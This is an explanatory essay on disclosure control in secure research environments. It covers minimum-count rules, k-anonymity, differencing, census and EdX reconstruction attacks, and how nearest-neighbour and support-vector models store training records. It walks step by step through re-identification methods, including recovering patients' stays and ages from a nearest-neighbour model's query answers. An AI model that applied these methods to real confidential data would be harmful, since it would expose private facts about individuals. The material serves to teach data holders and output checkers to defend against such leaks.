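# How trained machine-learning models reveal individual training records, and why k-anonymity rules made for tables do not catch it

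## How published results are checked, and what a trained model contains

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that organisations use to publish results from confidential records without revealing facts about the people in them. Researchers want to use such records from hospitals, tax authorities and census offices. For decades the results they took away were tables, graphs and regression coefficients, and the staff who checked these mostly looked at whether each figure was based on enough people. Machine learning has added trained models, which are computer programs that make predictions about new cases using internal numbers calculated from thousands or millions of records. Researchers usually want to take away the model file itself, because that is what a clinic or a company can use. Although a model is calculated from many people's records, some models contain a few of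 those records exactly, and others hold enough detail for an outsider to work records out.

Disclosure here means learning something about an identifiable person from a published result. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity disclosure, where an outsider attaches a name to a released record, from attribute disclosure, where an outsider links a value such as an income or a diagnosis to a person. The value need not be exact. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, gives the example of a figure showing that the richest person in a named village earned between €740,000 and €780,000. Whether that counts as a disclosure depends on how much uncertainty the data holder thinks is enough.

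### Secure research environments and the Five Safes

A secure research environment is a controlled computing facility where approved researchers analyse confidential data and staff check every result before it leaves. It is also called a trusted research environment, safe haven or secure processing environment. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a researcher with access to the age, medication and hospital admissions of 5,000 people. The researcher may publish the finding that people over 60 who take a certain drug go into hospital with heart problems less often, and by how much, but the 5,000 rows must stay inside the environment.

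Most environments organise their controls around a framework called the Five Safes, which began in 2003 as a description of the secure laboratory at the UK's Office for National Statistics. *Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, presents it as five questions about safe projects (is this a proper use of the data?), safe people (will these researchers handle the data properly?), safe settings (how far does the facility prevent misuse?), safe data (how much could the data themselves reveal?) and safe outputs (do the results reveal anything about a person?). Each is a matter of degree, so an environment that vets its researchers and tightly controls the setting can let them see very detailed records, even though such records score low on safe data.

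Of the five protections, only the check on outputs still applies once a table or a model is public, because anybody can then study it for as long as they like, with whatever other information they have. Green and colleagues describe how this check works at Eurostat's own centre in Luxembourg. The researcher visits in person, works on data that already carry some basic protection, and then tells the manager which results are to be released. The manager applies the guidelines and either releases each result or refuses it as too risky. Some centres apply their rules strictly. Others work by principles, which means that the checker starts from the rules but may release a result that breaks them or refuse one that meets them. According to the guidance page *Quantitative Data*, official statistics tend towards rules and research environments towards principles.

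### Three rules for a published figure

The oldest rule, the minimum-count rule, requires every published figure to be based on at least k people. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, by Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, illustrates the danger with a table in which a single female accountant from Cornwall has died of a new Covid variant. Anyone who knows of such an accountant can learn from the table how she died. Ritchie (2023) notes in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, a manual from a British project on partly automated checking, that textbooks set k at 3 because it is the only value with a clear statistical justification. If two people contribute to a total, either can subtract their own value to find the other's, but this doesn't work with three. Most organisations require 5 or 10, which leaves room for error and gives some protection against differencing.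 Differencing means subtracting one published figure from another to isolate a small group, and it is the main way that tables that pass the rule still leak information.

A large count does not prevent class disclosure, in which a result shows that everyone, or no one, in a group has some property. If a survey report states that all 200 students who answered had tried cannabis, the figure passes any minimum count in use but exposes each student whom a reader knows to have taken part. Some checkers act before the share reaches 100%; Hundepool gives a limit of 90% in a presentation of common rules of thumb. Others allow a zero that could not have been otherwise, such as a table in which no patient over 80 has a living parent, because it tells readers nothing new. Banning the figures 0% and 100% is not enough, as Green and colleagues point out, because other figures can imply them. A researcher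 who may not print that 0% of a group went to college can still print that 37% left school with no qualifications and 63% with school qualifications only, which add up to 100%.

Regressions need a different test because they have no table cells in which to count people. A regression estimates how an outcome such as income depends on other variables. Its residual degrees of freedom are N − K, where N is the number of records and K is the number of estimated coefficients, including the constant. When N equals K, as with 12 people and 12 coefficients, the regression generally reproduces every income exactly, so anyone who has the coefficients and knows a person's other variables can calculate that person's income. With 500 people and 12 coefficients, the regression gives an average pattern, from which individuals deviate by unknown amounts. Checkers commonly ask for at least 10 more records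 than coefficients. HBS (2025), a health data service in Northern Ireland, asks researchers to show more than 10 residual degrees of freedom and to base each correlation coefficient on at least 10 people.

### k-anonymity is a rule for records

People often use "k-anonymity" to mean the minimum-count rule. For example, *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) uses the term for the requirement that a query should not report on groups of fewer than k people. The original idea differs in a way that matters when the published result is a model.

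In *k-anonymity*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2002) considers organisations that release whole files of individual records after deleting the names. The Massachusetts commission that bought health insurance for state employees had given researchers such a file, covering about 135,000 employees and their families. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. Both files contained postcode, birth date and sex. Six people on the voter list shared Governor William Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his postcode, so his medical records were identifiable. Sweeney had estimated from census figures that these three variables probably made 87% of the US population unique.

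Quasi-identifiers are attributes that an outsider may know and use to single someone out. A released table satisfies k-anonymity if every record has the same combination of quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 other records. Here is an invented example with six patients, in which age, sex and postcode district are the quasi-identifiers.

| Row | Age | Sex | District | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
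| 1 | 30–39 | F | BS1 | asthma |
| 2 | 30–39 | F | BS1 | asthma |
| 3 | 30–39 | F | BS1 | diabetes |
| 4 | 60–69 | M | BS4 | diabetes |
| 5 | 60–69 | M | BS4 | diabetes |
| 6 | 60–69 | M | BS4 | diabetes |

Each combination appears in three rows, so the table is 3-anonymous. If the patient in row 6 were in the 70–79 band, he would be the only one with his combination, and the whole table would be only 1-anonymous, which guarantees no protection. The data holder could then make the values coarser, for example by merging the two age bands, or delete the row.

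Suppose a researcher publishes counts from these six patients instead of the rows. Among the women there are two cases of asthma and one of diabetes; among the men, none of asthma and three of diabetes. A checker with a minimum count of three would refuse both of the women's counts, even though the rows behind them are 3-anonymous, because the minimum-count rule covers every published cell, including cells defined by a diagnosis, while k-anonymity covers only the quasi-identifiers. The men's rows have a different problem. A reader who knows that a certain 64-year-old from BS4 is among the patients learns that he has diabetes, without needing to know which row is his. The privacy blogger Ted explains in *k-anonymity, the parent of all privacy definitions* that k-anonymity stops an outsider from matching a person to a record, but the harm lies in learning something sensitive about the person,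 which can happen without a match.

The same environment can apply one rule to incoming data and the other to outgoing results. In one environment that Kavianpour and colleagues studied, an outside organisation measures k for every incoming dataset before researchers see the records. Environments usually require each group in an outgoing result to include a minimum of 5 to 10 people.

### Safe and unsafe statistics

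Checkers cannot examine every result equally carefully, so they sort results by type. An unsafe statistic, such as a frequency table, a mean or a maximum, carries a real risk, so a checker must examine the particular case before releasing it. A safe statistic carries no meaningful risk, whatever the data, because of its mathematical form, so a checker can release it after a brief administrative check. Ritchie sorts results into fourteen groups on this basis. Regression coefficients and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, count as safe. Two groups, linked tables and cluster analysis, had no settled classification in 2023.

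Regression coefficients are considered safe to publish for two reasons. Each coefficient depends on all the records together, so none belongs to one person, and adding a person and rerunning the regression changes every coefficient, which defeats differencing. A known exception is a regression that is equivalent to a table of means. For example, a researcher might regress wages on smoking alone, using eleven non-smokers with a mean wage of £30,000 and one smoker who earns £52,000. The constant is £30,000 and the coefficient for smoking is £22,000, so their sum is the smoker's wage. This regression passes even the degrees-of-freedom test, with 12 records and 2 coefficients, but it is equivalent to a table of two means, one of which comes from a single person. Good practice therefore includes checking for regressions of this kind.

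Ritchie does not think such examples undermine the classification. A counterexample matters only if genuine research could plausibly lead to the disclosure, and a competent researcher has no reason to publish that regression. This standard is sensible for regressions, where the exceptions are rare and easy to spot. It is much less reassuring for machine learning, where some ordinary methods put people's records into the result.

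### What is in the file

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within thirty days of discharge. The training data contain one record for each past patient, with inputs such as age, diagnosis and number of earlier stays, and whether the patient was readmitted. A researcher chooses a type of model and a few settings, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the known outcomes as well as the settings allow. A logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, has one weight for each input plus a constant. A neural network may have millions of weights, on the connections between layers of simple units. Given a new patient's inputs, the trained model returns a prediction, such as a 0.83 probability of readmission. Researchers test the model on records they kept out of the training. If it does much better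 on the training records than on these, it has overfitted, which means that its parameters reflect chance details of particular records as well as the general pattern.

Ritchie and colleagues find that such a model resembles the safe statistics in some ways but differs in size and purpose. As with safe statistics, a complicated process produces the parameters, no parameter obviously belongs to one person, and training again with an extra record should change all of them. A very large statistical model has about a hundred coefficients, while a machine-learning model may have millions of parameters. A statistician asks whether tall people are better at basketball than short people, while the user of a machine-learning model asks how good a particular person is likely to be. Fine detail helps a model answer questions about individuals accurately, but disclosure control tries to blur that detail.

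The degrees-of-freedom rule requires at least ten more records than parameters. Preen and Smith note that a checker can calculate the equivalent for a machine-learning model by counting a neural network's weights, or the values that define the branches in a set of decision trees. A network with a million weights and 100,000 training records falls short by more than 900,000 records. Taken literally, the rule would bar most large networks from release. That may be too strict, since a network with more weights than records does not necessarily reproduce its records, and the rule was developed for much smaller models.

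A trained model's file holds more than parameters. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) lists what a researcher may be exporting. This includes the architecture, which is the layout fixed before training, such as the number of units in each layer. It also includes the parameters and the configuration, which can include the names of variables in the dataset. Neural-network software often saves the state of the training process when it stopped, so that somebody can resume it later. Some types of model, such as nearest-neighbour models and support-vector machines, also contain some or all of the training records, because they cannot make predictions without them.

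A checker may well not notice training data in a model file, because these files are usually in binary form, which people cannot read directly. Ritchie and colleagues printed one such file in readable form. It described a simple regression on four observations of two variables, and it included all four observations.

### What an outsider can see, and what an outsider can work out

How much an outsider can learn depends first on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model file, with its structure and parameters; a researcher who posts the file on a public website gives everyone this access. Query access means being able to send inputs to the model and see its answers without having the file, as when doctors enter a patient's details on a web page and get a risk score. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models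 from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, judge white-box access riskier in general, although query access, which takes the attacker more work, can also seriously harm anyone whose data went into the model.

For simple models, there is little difference between being able to query the model and having its file. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues point out that an outsider who knows that a model is a logistic regression can work out its weights from its answers. With five inputs, there are six unknowns, the five weights and an intercept. Converting an exact probability p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), gives one linear equation in those unknowns, so six well-chosen queries are enough to recover them all.

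An outsider with either kind of access may attempt three different things.

- Membership inference is working out whether a given record was in the training data. If all the training records came from an HIV clinic, learning that a neighbour's record was among them reveals the neighbour's diagnosis.
- Attribute inference is working out an unknown value in a partly known training record. An outsider who knows a patient's age, weight and prescribed dose might use a dosing model to infer a genetic trait that affects the dose.
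- Reconstruction is recovering training records, in whole or in part, from a model or a set of statistics. Ritchie and colleagues reproduce a picture that researchers recovered from a model trained on public images, similar to the original but not identical.

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues use "model inversion" to mean attribute inference, while Ritchie and colleagues use it for attempts to re-create the training data.

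There is no agreed standard for how closely a recovered picture must match the original before it counts as a disclosure, a problem that tables seldom raise. People recognise faces from poor copies, and a clinician may recognise an unusual tumour from a rough image. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the statistical and computing traditions weigh such cases differently. Computer scientists tend to measure how often an attack succeeds, while data holders also worry that someone could believe they had identified a person, because public trust suffers whether or not the identification is correct.

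### Where the environments stood in the early 2020s

Kavianpour and colleagues studied how secure research environments check results before release. They invited 73 people and interviewed 22, from 16 providers in the United Kingdom and three abroad, for about two hours each. All 22 allowed the release of traditional results, such as tables and graphs, subject to a minimum count. Seven set the minimum at 5, two set it at 10, and eight varied it with the study and the data.

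There was no such agreement about models. Five participants allowed researchers to export them, eight forbade it and five would consider it in future. Nine said that checking algorithms and code was very difficult, because a malicious researcher could hide individual records in, for instance, a model's weights. An honest researcher can cause the same leak unintentionally by overtraining a model. Staff at the environments knew of no tool for checking such files, and no participant thought that software could yet replace a human checker. Jefferson and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the interviews, concluded that no environment had mature processes or tools for checking models, and that the manual checks were probably not fit for purpose.

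The interviews cover a minority of those invited, mostly people from technical teams, and published accounts disagree on the numbers. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues report 14 British environments and 6 international ones. Still, the choice of sample is unlikely to explain the finding, because environments that agreed to a two-hour interview about new capabilities would, if anything, probably be ahead of the rest. Specialist tools and guidance have appeared since, though *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) still describes the checking of models as a recent practice.

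Checkers who receive a request to export a model can treat it like a table or like a copy of the data. They release a table if its counts are large enough. They refuse to release a copy of the data, or even a single row, unless the data are already public or the participants have agreed to share them. The first approach would release a model file that contains patients' records, and the second would block models that reveal nothing about anyone. Checkers therefore need to know whether a trained model is more like a table or a copy of the data.

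## What a minimum count protects in a table, and how tables still leak

A single table that passes a minimum-count rule usually protects the people in it. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients and their average length of stay in each of six age bands, and the smallest band, for the oldest patients, holds 12 people. Each patient is in one band and so affects one count and one average. If the average stay in the oldest band is 9 days, a reader can work out that those 12 patients spent 108 days in hospital in total, but not how long any one of them stayed. A patient in that band who subtracts her own stay learns only the total for the other 11. The table has 12 figures, so a checker can read all of them in a minute.

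This protection depends on conditions that the rule does not mention. The data holder must publish few figures from the same data, and readers must not be able to isolate any groups other than those the checker counted. There must be no other published information about the same people that a reader could combine with the table. The people in a cell must also differ from one another. All of these conditions can fail in ordinary published statistics, even when everyone follows the rule.

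### Subtracting one safe count from another

Suppose a research team reports that 12 people aged 16 to 24 in a town have a certain condition. A year later another team, using the same records but a slightly different definition of youth, reports 11 cases among people aged 16 to 23. Both counts pass a minimum of ten. Subtracting the second from the first shows that one 24-year-old has the condition, a count that a checker applying the minimum would have refused to release.

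The harm depends on what else the teams published. If they also gave group sizes of 140 and 139, the records contain only one 24-year-old, and anyone who knows her learns her diagnosis. If the sizes were 140 and 110, the patient is one of thirty 24-year-olds, and a reader learns much less.

A checker can prevent differencing only by comparing each new request with everything already released, which soon becomes impractical. *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) describes how computer scientists began in the 1970s to look for ways to answer statistical questions from a database without exposing anyone. One idea was to refuse any question that would single out a person. But the work of checking grew exponentially as questions accumulated, and theorists eventually showed that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method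 stays fast as the problem grows.

### A crowd with one diagnosis

In the invented table of six patients, all three men had diabetes, so 3-anonymity did not hide their diagnosis. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) measure this weakness in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* by counting the different sensitive values in a group rather than the people. They call this count the group's effective anonymity. It is one for the three men, and it would still be one for forty men who all had diabetes.

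Privacy researchers have therefore proposed stricter versions of k-anonymity. The ℓ-diversity rule requires a mixture of sensitive values in every group, and t-closeness requires each group's mixture to resemble the whole file's. Both make groups much larger, which limits detailed research. In a census file that Ganta and colleagues processed with k = 10, the average group had 45 people under plain k-anonymity, close to 450 under ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 5, and close to 1,300 under t-closeness with t = 0.4.

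### Two releases that nobody checked together

In Ganta and colleagues' main example, two hospitals in the same city each publish an anonymised file of their discharged patients. Alice is 28, lives in zip code 13012 and has visited both hospitals, and her employer knows this. He looks for her group in each file.

| File | Alice's group | Diagnoses in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, 4-anonymous | Under 30, zip code starting 130 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (two patients) |
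| Second hospital, 6-anonymous | Under 35, zip code starting 130 | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (two patients), cancer (two patients) |

Neither file alone reveals her diagnosis. AIDS is the only condition in both groups, so the employer learns why she went.

To measure how often this would happen, Ganta and colleagues took two census-based files, one of 30,162 people and one of 70,187. From each they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, made each sample 5-anonymous independently, and treated occupation as the secret. Comparing groups across the two samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the smaller file and about 60% in the larger one. An attacker could guess the occupation with at least a one-in-four chance of being right for more than 60% and around 95% of them, respectively. Requiring ℓ-diversity or t-closeness reduced the exposure, but much of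 it remained, because two groups that each contain varied occupations may still have only one in common.

These figures come from an experiment that favours the attacker. It assumes that he knows who is in both files and can find each person's group. It also gives each person the same occupation in both files, whereas two hospitals may well record different diagnoses for the same patient. Larger values of k also lowered the success rate. Ganta and colleagues don't regard k-anonymity as a mistake because of these results, since its designers did not intend it for independent releases. But independent releases are normal, and two hospitals, or two research environments with copies of the same national dataset, have no checker in common.

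### Rebuilding records from many tables

Suppose a firm with eleven employees publishes eleven average salaries, each covering ten people and leaving out a different person. A reader can multiply each average by ten to get the total pay of the ten people it covers. Each employee appears in ten of the eleven totals, so adding the totals and dividing by ten gives the combined pay of the whole staff. Subtracting the total that leaves out Ann gives Ann's salary, and the same subtraction works for everyone else.

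No firm would publish those eleven averages, but an attacker doesn't need such neat groups. Each published figure is an equation whose unknowns are people's values, and enough equations determine those values. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that enough sufficiently accurate counts determine almost the whole database. Garfinkel and colleagues stress that the groups can be random and that the number of counts needed is surprisingly small. Adding errors to the counts makes both the reconstruction and the statistics less accurate. The minimum-count rule offers no general defence, because it limits how small each group may be but not how many groups a data holder may publish.

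Garfinkel and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an invented block of seven residents, in a world with two races and two sexes. The statistical agency withholds any figure that rests on fewer than three people, and some others that would allow subtraction. It publishes this much:

| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
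| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Black female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |

With patience, a reader can work out the whole block on paper.

1. The ages of the four black residents add up to 194, and those of the three black females to 110. The fourth black resident is therefore a man of 84, although the agency withheld the row for black men.
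2. The three males' ages add up to 132, which leaves 48 for the two white males. The median male is 30, so they are 30 and 18.
3. The three white residents' ages add up to 72, so the white woman is 24.
4. The median black female is 36, so the other two have 74 years between them. The black residents' median of 51 is halfway between 36 and 66, which makes them 66 and 8.
5. The six adults' ages add up to 258 and those of the four married adults to 216. The two single adults must share the remaining 42 years, and only the residents aged 18 and 24 fit.

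Garfinkel and colleagues gave the problem to general-purpose solving software, which took about two seconds on a 2013 laptop. A faster program took less than a tenth of a second. Withholding more rows gives only limited protection. Without the rows for males and females, eight different sets of residents fit the table, but four of the seven people appear in all eight.

A minimum count of ten would have removed every row in this table, so the example shows only that a minimum of three is too weak for a block this small. Large-scale evidence comes from a real census.

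### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. Many were for single census blocks, the smallest areas it uses, and some blocks have only one resident. It protected the tables mainly by swapping, which means exchanging the locations of some households with those of similar households elsewhere, and then by adding people up into counts. It applied stricter rules to files of individual records, which could cover only a 10% sample and could not name any area with fewer than 100,000 people.

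*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), a study by Census Bureau staff and contractors, tested whether the published tables still revealed individual records. It used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables and treated each figure as an equation about the residents of a block. Two of the tables together fix the number of males and females in each of 38 age bands, so the reconstructed records always had the right sex and age band. Only race, ethnicity and exact age within a band remained uncertain.

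For each block, the team then calculated how far two sets of records could differ in age band, race or ethnicity and still produce the same tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they could not differ at all. Outsiders can do this calculation from the published figures alone, so they can be certain they have recovered the Bureau's file for those blocks, though the file still contains the swaps. An earlier run without two of the 34 tables had given certainty for 83 million people, so adding those two tables determined the records of another 14 million.

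The reconstructed records have no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to commercial databases, bought around 2010, that listed names, addresses and birth dates. This attached a race and ethnicity to 166 million named people. Of these matches, 68 million (41%) were correct when checked against the confidential census responses.

Critics replied that guessing could produce similar results. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, examined an earlier version of the Bureau's experiment, in which 46.48% of the reconstructed people matched a real resident of their block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. They simulated 10,000 blocks and found that a randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched somebody in the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would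 be correct 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's result. In blocks with fewer than ten people, however, guessing matched age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau matched all four characteristics about 20% of the time.

*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) takes the simulation as evidence that the reconstruction reveals only what the statistics are meant to reveal. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) objects that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each attaches different identities to the records.

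Muralidhar's objection does not apply to the 97 million people whose records have only one solution, according to the calculation of how far the solutions can differ. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) point out in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* that the guessing simulation counts a guess as correct if anyone in the block fits it. An attacker who always guessed "50-year-old woman" would therefore score 57%, though fewer than 1% of people are 50-year-old women. A fair test has to pair each guess with a different person.

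Abowd and colleagues ran that test, and the results support the critics on the overall total. The table shows how often each method gave the right race and ethnicity when using the commercial names. The last column covers people who were the only person of their sex and age band in a block with a single solution, and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one in that block.

| Method | Everyone matched | Unique people who differ from their neighbours |
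|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Guessing the block's commonest race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9% | 20.9% |

The Bureau concentrates on the last column because a good guess need not be a leak. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in 2020, so a reader can guess any resident's race with high confidence, even if that resident never filled in the form. A leak is something a reader could not have learned without the person's own record. In the last column, the neighbours' answers are misleading, so guesses based on them fail, but the reconstruction still succeeds because it uses the person's own answer.

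I find the Bureau's case convincing for this group but weak for the headline figure of 68 million, because guessing would also produce most of it. The group had about 908,000 members in the commercial data, of whom the attack matched 587,000 and got 560,000 right. With accurate names, sexes and ages for the whole population, the group would have had 3.4 million members, and the attack would have been right about 2.3 million. The attack revealed race and ethnicity, which Ruggles and Van Riper consider not very sensitive and often available elsewhere. The Bureau answers that a similar attack could reveal whether a child is adopted or whether a couple is of the same sex, but it did not try to reconstruct those facts.

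The 2010 census tables included cells with one person in them, so the census experiment did not directly test the count rule either. Abowd and colleagues estimated that the 1980 census rules, which withheld small cells, would have removed up to 87.7% of the block tables used for drawing voting districts. A count rule could have blocked much of the attack by removing most of the detail, but it would still have guaranteed no protection unless the Bureau also withheld enough other cells to stop people from working out the small counts by subtraction. For 2020 the Bureau chose differential privacy, which adds controlled random error to the figures.

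### An anonymised file of online students

Harvard and MIT published data on 476,532 students who had taken their online courses on EdX. Specialists used k-anonymity with k = 5 to make the file comply with US student-privacy law. They applied the rule separately to 17 overlapping sets of quasi-identifiers, rather than to all the quasi-identifiers together. One set was a student's gender, birth year, country and number of forum posts in one course.

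Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, combined the sets and found that 33,925 students, or 7.1%, were unique. Many had left their gender, birth year or education blank, which makes a match uncertain, but 9,125 were unique however one filled in the blanks. The list of courses a student had taken, which was one of the 17 sets, was by itself unique for 245 students. Cohen suspects that the specialists first made the file 5-anonymous on courses and then deleted rows to satisfy the other sets, which broke up some groups of five.

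Cohen then paid $119.95 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruitment search and looked for 135 of the unique students, using the course certificates that people display on their profiles. Three matched, and the file showed that each had also enrolled in a course without completing it, which their profiles did not mention. Cohen is 90–95% confident in these matches but could not confirm them, because the university's ethics board had forbidden contact with the students. The yield was low, but it shows that a stranger with a small budget could learn something private from a file that experts had made k-anonymous.

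Cohen shows that treating every column as a quasi-identifier does not give a general guarantee. Anonymising methods often try to hide no more than necessary, and a reader can sometimes work out hidden values from this. Suppose a 2-anonymous file shows two people of the same age and hides whether each is rich. If both were rich, or neither was, the method could have left that information in and still had two identical rows. A reader who knows how the method works can conclude that exactly one of them is rich. Cohen proves that for some kinds of data, whenever a method coarsens values in fixed steps and hides as little as possible, a reader can undo much of the coarsening for a substantial share of the records. The proof uses specially constructed data with many columns, and Cohen did not test real anonymising software, none of which is known to hide strictly as little as possible. The result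 is therefore more a warning about the definition of k-anonymity than a practical attack.

### Where tables and models differ

It is better to compare releases by how many overlapping statistics they contain, how easily people can read those statistics, and whether they include records outright than to treat tables as safe and models as unsafe. A logistic regression with five inputs is a model with six numbers, while the 2010 census tables contained 150 billion numbers, from which an outsider could recover the records of 97 million people.

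Each person affects one cell in a single ordinary table, but affected many cells across the census tables. A random forest groups the same people once for each tree, and training a neural network can make every weight depend on every record. The minimum-count rule becomes less informative as these overlaps build up, because it checks each group separately.

Being able to read a table matters mostly to the person checking it. A checker can see a cell with one person in it, or a group in which everybody has the same diagnosis, and can at least attempt the arithmetic on a block of seven residents. With a model, the checker can't look through a million weights and see which ones depend heavily on one patient, and may not even know which people to count for a given weight.

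An attacker who starts from counts has to reconstruct the records, and can be certain of them only where the published figures allow a single solution. If a model file includes training records, the attacker can open the file and read them.

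## Nearest-neighbour and support-vector models store training records

Nearest-neighbour models and support-vector machines are the clearest cases of a model file that contains people's records. Both are instance-based models, which predict by comparing a new case with stored training records. Researchers often use them on the medical and administrative tables in secure research environments.

### A nearest-neighbour model is the training table

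Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a new patient will stay. A nearest-neighbour model finds the five past patients who most resemble the new one and returns the average of their stays. If the outcome is a category, such as readmitted or not, the model returns the most common category among the five. It measures resemblance with a distance function, which usually takes the difference between two patients on each input, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

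Training a nearest-neighbour model means saving the training table. According to *Nearest Neighbors*, a guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the model "simply stores instances of the training data". The library may arrange the rows in a tree-shaped index to find neighbours faster, but the model still contains the same rows. The exported file therefore contains every patient's inputs and outcome, so a data holder who would refuse to release the table has the same reason to refuse to release the file.

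The k in k-nearest neighbours is the number of neighbours whose outcomes go into each prediction, whereas the k in k-anonymity is the minimum number of records that share the same quasi-identifiers. A checker who is correctly told that a model has a k of 10 and that every prediction averages ten people could mistake this for a minimum count of ten. The file still lists each patient separately, and if one of them has a unique combination of age, sex and postcode, the file is only 1-anonymous. Raising k to 50 makes the predictions smoother but leaves every record in the file.

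### Recovering records from the answers alone

The hospital could keep the file on its own server and let outsiders send queries. They would not see the table, but the answers would still be averages over overlapping groups of patients. In an invented example with age as the only input and k = 5, these are the seven youngest patients in the table.

| Patient | Age | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|
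| A | 61 | 4 |
| B | 63 | 2 |
| C | 64 | 7 |
| D | 66 | 5 |
| E | 69 | 12 |
| F | 72 | 3 |
| G | 75 | 30 |

An outsider knows the ages and stays of A, B, C and D, and knows that they are the youngest.

1. The outsider enters an age of 60. The nearest five are A to E, and the model returns 6.0 days, which makes 30 days in total. A to D account for 18 of them, so E stayed 12 days.
2. The outsider raises the age little by little. Just above 66.5 the answer drops to 5.8, because F is now closer than A. One patient has left the average and one has joined it, so the change equals (F's stay − A's stay)/5. The drop of 0.2 means that F stayed one day less than A, which is 3 days.
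3. The place where the answer changed gives F's age. It lies halfway between A's age and F's, so F is 72.
4. The next change comes at 69, where G replaces B and the answer jumps to 11.4. That is a rise of 5.6, so G stayed 28 days longer than B, or 30 days, and is 75.

The outsider can continue through the whole table. With n patients of different ages there are n − 4 different averages and n unknown stays, so the outsider is four equations short, and knowing four adjacent patients makes up the difference. The outsider can also work out the ages, except those of E and every fifth patient after E, which can only be narrowed to a range (between 66 and 72 for E). With k = 10 the same method works for someone who knows nine adjacent patients, even though every answer then averages ten people and would pass a minimum count of ten. This is differencing again, but it does not need a second published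 table, because the outsider can produce as many averages as needed by changing one number on a form.

The attack in the example would be harder with several inputs, because a query could move in many directions and the changes would be harder to interpret. Rounding the web page's answers to whole days would also hide the drop from 6.0 to 5.8. But some common settings make the attack easier. scikit-learn can weight neighbours by the inverse of their distance. As a query approaches a patient's exact values, that patient's weight grows without limit, so the answer approaches the patient's own outcome. scikit-learn can also average everyone within a fixed radius, which in a sparse part of the data may be one person. In both cases the attacker needs to know only the person's inputs.

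### How a support-vector machine chooses the records it keeps

A support-vector machine draws a boundary between two groups, such as patients who were readmitted and patients who were not. Write yᵢ = +1 for a training patient who was readmitted and −1 for one who was not. For a new patient with inputs x, the model calculates

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

and predicts readmission if f(x) is positive. Here xᵢ stands for the inputs of training patient i, αᵢ is a weight of zero or more that the training program gives that patient, and b is a constant. The kernel K measures how similar two patients are. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* lists several kernels, and the library's default is the radial basis function, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²). It equals 1 when two patients are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different, at a speed that depends on γ. Each patient with a positive weight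 thus pulls similar new patients towards his or her own outcome.

To find the weights, the program solves an optimisation problem. A kernel is equivalent to converting each patient's inputs into a longer list of numbers φ(x) and multiplying two such lists together, so that K(xᵢ, x) = φ(xᵢ)·φ(x). The program looks for a weight vector w, a constant b and slack values ζᵢ that

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ζᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b) ≥ 1 − ζᵢ and ζᵢ ≥ 0 for every patient i.

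Making w small widens the margin, which is the strip on either side of the boundary where f(x) lies between −1 and +1. Ideally, every training patient would be on the correct side of the boundary and outside this strip. The slack ζᵢ measures how far patient i falls short of that, and the researcher chooses C to set how heavily to penalise shortfalls.

The αᵢ are the multipliers that attach these conditions to the quantity being minimised. At the best solution, w = Σ αᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ), and substituting this into w·φ(x) + b gives the formula for f(x). A condition that a patient meets with room to spare does not affect the solution, so its multiplier is zero. That leaves three cases.

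- If yᵢf(xᵢ) is above 1, the patient is safely on the correct side and αᵢ = 0.
- If yᵢf(xᵢ) is exactly 1, the patient is on the edge of the margin and αᵢ can lie anywhere from 0 to C.
- If yᵢf(xᵢ) is below 1, the patient is inside the margin or on the wrong side, and αᵢ = C.

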